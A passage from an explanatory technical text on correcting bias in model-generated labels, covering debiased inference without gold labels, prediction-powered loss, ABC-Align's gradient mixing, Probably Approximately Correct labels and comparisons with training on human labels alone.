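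Seed sets are also often unrepresentative, for instance when developers choose equal numbers of pages at each score. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to divide each page's correction by the probability that the page was chosen. A page with a one-in-ten chance then counts ten times as much as a page that was certain to be chosen. The remedy requires that developers know these probabilities and that every page had some chance of being chosen.

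### Testing a student on its labeller's labels

Suppose a labeller labels 90% of pages correctly. One student copies all of its labels, while another copies the correct ones and fixes half of the mistakes. On a test set with true labels, the first student scores 90% and the second 95%. On a test set with the labeller's labels, the first scores 100% and the second 95%, so a developer using that test set would choose the worse student.

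*Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) measured a gap of this kind in a US Department of Energy archive of scientific records. The archive's subject labels come from routine indexing rather than a single model, but they raise the same problem. For broad subject categories, models trained on these labels reached a micro-F1 of about 0.64 when the test labels came from the same process, but 0.37 on 1,000 records whose labels Vasquez had checked by hand. Micro-F1 pools the decisions about all categories, so common categories count most.

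For specific keywords, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.03, but these figures are not comparable because the test with the archive's own labels limited the models to their highest-ranked candidates and the test with checked labels did not. Vasquez argues that the drop is too large for this difference to explain, but did not test the effects of the labels and the limit separately. Vasquez alone checked the labels, so some of the drop could also reflect one person's judgement.

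A trusted set can correct a student's test score the same way it corrects a count. Suppose a student agrees with the labeller on 95% of a large test set. On 500 trusted pages, it agrees with the labeller on 94% and with people on 88%. Subtracting that 6-point gap from 95% gives a corrected accuracy of 89%.

### Doing without human labels

Egami and Shin propose a method for studies that have no trusted set. It needs at least three imperfect labellers and, like the earlier agreement methods, works out their error rates from how often they agree. Those methods assume that labellers' errors are independent among examples of the same true class. Egami and Shin assume this only among examples that also have the same observed features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the text. Their method therefore allows for all the labellers doing worse on long texts, if length is one of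 the features.

The method then replaces each label with a number that is right on average. If labeller $j$ marks a share $\eta_{j1}$ of the truly positive examples as positive, and a share $\eta_{j0}$ of the truly negative ones, its label $X_j$ (1 or 0) becomes

$$M_j = \frac{X_j - \eta_{j0}}{\eta_{j1} - \eta_{j0}}.$$

With shares of 90% and 20%, a positive label becomes 1.14 and a negative one −0.29. These values average 1 over the truly positive examples and 0 over the truly negative ones. With three labellers, the method combines them as

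$$H = M_1M_2 + M_1M_3 + M_2M_3 - 2M_1M_2M_3.$$

This has the same averages, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel. The result is useful for totals and regressions, but it cannot show whether a particular label is right.

Each labeller must be able to distinguish the classes for every kind of example. If all three always mark well-formatted pages as good, both shares are 100% for those pages and the formula divides by zero. Researchers also need some reason to believe that at least one labeller is better than chance. With three labellers and two classes, researchers cannot use the data to test the independence assumption, because there are seven unknown quantities and only seven independent facts to estimate them from. A fourth labeller makes six checks possible, but passing them does not prove independence.

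Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China, estimating how accusations of wrongdoing at prefecture level relate to whether officials report the complaint upward. With expert labels, the regression coefficient was −1.04. With labels from a single language model, it ranged from −1.87 to −0.39, depending on the model. The new method gave −0.84 using labels from three models, while a method that also used 500 expert labels gave −1.28.

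Both corrected estimates were reasonably close, but their confidence intervals were not equally reliable. Over repeated resampling, the 95% intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time for the new method, 98% for the one with 500 expert labels, and between 15% and 57% for single models. The new method reached 95% in a simulation where the independence assumption held, so shared errors probably explain at least some of the shortfall. Two of the three labellers were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, although the paper recommends treating models from one family as a single group.

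### Correcting the loss with human labels

The subtraction that corrects a count can also correct a student's training. Let $L_n$ be the student's average loss on $n$ human-labelled examples, and $L_n^f$ its loss on the same examples with the labeller's labels. Let $L_N^f$ be its loss on $N$ other examples with the labeller's labels. The prediction-powered loss is

$$L = L_n + \lambda\,(L_N^f - L_n^f).$$

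The two terms in brackets have the same expected value, so the loss is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the student learns from the labeller's labels on the large set, and the difference $L_n - L_n^f$ offsets the labeller's average error. Unlike the loss corrections in the previous section, this method needs no transition matrix and allows the labeller's errors to depend on the features in any way.

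Pham and colleagues use a close relative of this loss and show what it does to individual examples. An example without a human label keeps the labeller's label $\hat y$ as its target. An example with the human label $z$ gets the target

$$\hat y + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z - \hat y).$$

If a quarter of the examples have human labels, the multiplier is 4. When the labeller marks one of these examples 1 and a human marks it 0, the target becomes $1 + 4 \times (0 - 1) = -3$. The target falls below 0 because the correction must also offset similar errors on the examples that nobody checked. If only 1% of examples have human labels, the target for the same disagreement is −99. A few human labels then have so much influence that training depends heavily on which examples people happened to label.

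The team used the method to fine-tune two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on pairs of images labelled by which one people prefer. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supplied the missing labels and agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. These are the scores from PickScore, a model that predicts people's preferences:

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
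|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, using a quarter of the human labels worked about as well as using all of them. On a second dataset, all the methods that used preference labels scored within 0.1 points of one another. The team also kept the human labels at about 1,200 pairs while adding more labels from Qwen. Without correction, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 Qwen labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

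Corrected training with CLIP's labels raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.76 to 21.90, almost as much as training with Qwen's labels did. This is hard to explain, because the labels from CLIP, an older model, agreed with people only about half of the time and so contained almost no information about human preferences. With SDXL, CLIP's labels added nothing, as one would expect. Some of the improvement in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smaller generator, may therefore have causes other than the content of the labels. The evaluation also relied on models, including an AI judge that rated the corrected generator above even one trained entirely on human labels. A judge that tends to favour the same images as Qwen would favour a generator trained on Qwen's labels.

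### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

An unbiased correction based on few human labels can be so noisy that it does more harm than the labeller's bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore correct only part of the bias. Their method works on the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the student's weights. It combines three average gradients:

$$\hat g = (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{check}} + a\,g_{\text{human}} + b\,g_{\text{large}}.$$

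Here $g_{\text{human}}$ is computed from the human-labelled examples with their human labels, $g_{\text{check}}$ from the same examples with the labeller's labels, and $g_{\text{large}}$ from the large set with the labeller's labels. Let $B$ be the average gradient under the labeller's labels minus the average under true labels. Since $g_{\text{check}}$ and $g_{\text{large}}$ have the same average, the bias of $\hat g$ is $(1-a)B$ for any $b$, so an unbiased method has to set $a = 1$.

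If the large set is very large and $b$ has its best value, the mean squared error of $\hat g$ is

$$(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of human-labelled examples and $B^2$ is the squared length of $B$. $S$ is the part of the variation between examples' human-label gradients that their labeller-label gradients cannot predict. With $a = 1$ the error is $S/n$, and no number of additional labels from the labeller can reduce it. The error is smallest at

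$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

With $B^2 = 0.04$ and $S = 20$, the formulas give:

| Human-labelled examples | Best $a$ | Error at the best $a$ | Error of an unbiased method | Error with the labeller's labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.033 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

With 100 human labels, the unbiased correction has five times the error of making no correction, but with 2,000 it is nearly as good as the best mixture.

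Developers do not know $B$ or $S$, so the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training. One version estimates $B^2$ by splitting the human-labelled examples in half. For each half, it computes the difference between the gradient under the labeller's labels and the gradient under human labels. It then takes the dot product of the two differences. The random errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out and leave $B^2$.

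The calculation covers a single training step, and $n$ counts only the human-labelled examples in that step's batch. Over thousands of steps, random errors partly cancel, but a bias that is always in the same direction does not. The best $a$ for one step may therefore leave too much bias in the finished student. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains as long as $a$ is below 1, and describe a variant that gradually removes that bias.

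The method also uses a single value of $a$ for every kind of example. If the labeller is strongly biased against lecture transcripts, but transcripts make up only 3% of pages, the average bias may be small. The method would then set $a$ low, and most of the bias against transcripts would remain.

The most relevant experiment used labels from real models. The student learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. It had human labels for 5% of a dataset of roughly 80,000 pairs and a labeller's labels for most of the rest. Frankel and colleagues tried four labellers, the last of them a model whose scoring layer was random:

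| Labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | Both, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align was the most accurate method with every labeller, but its theory cannot explain the whole advantage. The random labeller agreed with people no more often than chance, so ignoring it should have been best, yet ABC-Align gained five points over human labels alone. Perhaps mixing in other labels kept the student from overfitting the human ones. The student also did better with the labeller that agreed with people 74% of the time than with the one that agreed 82%.

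Most of the other tests flipped true labels at random. With human labels for 1% of the pairs and 20% of the other labels flipped, ABC-Align reached 77%, the unbiased correction 70%, and human labels alone 64%. Random flips are an easy case for a method that relies heavily on the labeller, because they do not change which answer is more likely to be labelled "preferred".

Another test compared fixed mixtures with automatically adjusted ones. The best fixed mixtures scored about 69% with some bias allowed and 67% without, a gap of about 2 points. The automatically adjusted mixtures scored 68% and 64%, a gap of about 4 points. About half of ABC-Align's lead in this test therefore came from poor tuning of the unbiased method.

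The method also worked when the student was a language model that generates answers. With 5% trusted labels, it was about three points ahead of the unbiased correction at ranking pairs of answers, and 1.5 to 2 points ahead on school mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, the trusted labels came from automatic checks of the final answers instead of from people.

### Choosing which labels people check

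Developers can also spend human effort on the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, present a way to do this that limits the errors in the finished dataset. The developer chooses a maximum share of wrong labels $\epsilon$ and a risk $\alpha$, such as 5% for each. The final labels $\tilde Y_i$ then satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\tilde Y_i \neq Y_i\} \le \epsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\alpha,$$

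where $Y_i$ is the label an expert would give example $i$ and $n$ is the size of the dataset.

The method needs an uncertainty score for each of the labeller's labels. Experts first label a random sample, which shows how many confident labels are wrong. For each possible cut-off, the method computes an upper limit on the share of the whole dataset that lies below the cut-off and has a wrong label. It then raises the cut-off until this limit would exceed $\epsilon$, and experts label everything above it. In a hypothetical case with a random sample of 1,000 and three possible cut-offs, the figures might be:

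| Uncertainty cut-off | Examples that keep the labeller's label | Wrong labels among them, as a share of the whole dataset | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 6.5% | 7.8% |

With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the developer would choose 0.2, and experts would label the remaining 40%.

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the uncertainty scores. If a labeller is confidently wrong about many examples, the random sample reveals this and the cut-off falls. Lu and Smith's remedy of replacing the most uncertain labels had no such safeguard, and it failed to improve accuracy on their harder tasks. Poor scores do reduce the savings. Candès and colleagues measured these as the share of examples that experts did not have to label, with $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ both at 5%:

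| Task and labeller | Labeller's error rate | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles, GPT-4o | 38% | 14% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming, GPT-4o | 25% | 28% |
| Misinformation, GPT-4o | 19% | 18% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes, ResNet-152 | 22% | 60% |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on misinformation than ResNet-152, an image classifier, was on photographs, but it saved far fewer expert labels because its uncertainty scores were worse at separating right labels from wrong ones. GPT-4o stated its confidence in words, while ResNet-152's scores came from its class probabilities. A fixed rule that accepted all labels with a stated uncertainty below 10% would have left 10% of the global-warming labels wrong, twice the limit.

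On the political-bias task, using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Candès and colleagues raised the saving to 42% by training a small model to choose between the two labellers for each article and estimate how uncertain the chosen label was. Newer language models would probably save more. If a labeller's overall error rate is safely below $\epsilon$, experts need to label only the random sample.

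The limit applies to the whole dataset, so the remaining errors may be concentrated in one part of it. If lecture transcripts make up 3% of the pages, all of them could be mislabeled without exceeding a 5% limit. A developer who cares about transcripts would have to run the procedure on them separately.

### Training on the human labels alone

A developer can also discard the weak labels and train only on the trusted ones, rather than using the trusted labels to repair the weak ones. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) compared this approach with several methods for learning from weak labels, which used a clean validation set to choose their settings. Fine-tuning a model directly on the same validation examples did better in almost all cases, and on most datasets it could overtake the other methods once there were more than ten human labels per class.

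Without any clean validation data, the methods for weak labels did no better than the weak labels themselves. Their apparent success had therefore depended on human labels, whose cost was often left out of comparisons. When these methods continued training on the clean examples, they lost almost all their advantage over simply fine-tuning a model on the weak labels and then on the human labels.

*Stronger Than You Think* (2024) replied that the usual benchmarks were too simple. On tasks with more classes, less balanced data or specialist subjects, matching weak supervision often took more than 1,000 human labels.

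These findings are compatible because the number of human labels needed depends on the task and the labeller. In the earlier calculation, an unbiased method overtakes the labeller's labels at $S/B^2$ examples, which came to 500. This number is higher for a more accurate labeller, which has a smaller $B$, and lower for an easier task, which has a smaller $S$.

In Frankel and colleagues' experiments, the effect of adding model labels to roughly 4,000 human labels depended on the labeller's accuracy. Even without correction, adding labels from the most accurate labeller improved the student, while adding labels from one that agreed with people 66% of the time made it worse. The task also matters, since human labels kept a slight advantage in Kurniawan and colleagues' study of tweets but not in Philippov and colleagues' study of word senses.

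Fine-tuning a classifier on the model-generated labels first and the human labels afterwards uses both sets and doesn't require an estimate of the labelling model's error rates. The human labels can correct an error the classifier has learned only if they include enough examples of it. For example, if the model mislabelled thousands of lecture transcripts, a small random set of human labels may cover too few transcripts to correct the classifier.

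Human labels used for training or for choosing settings can't also be used to test the student fairly. A developer who trains on 900 of 1,000 human labels has only 100 left for testing. With 100 labels, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, which is too large to detect most of the differences between these methods.
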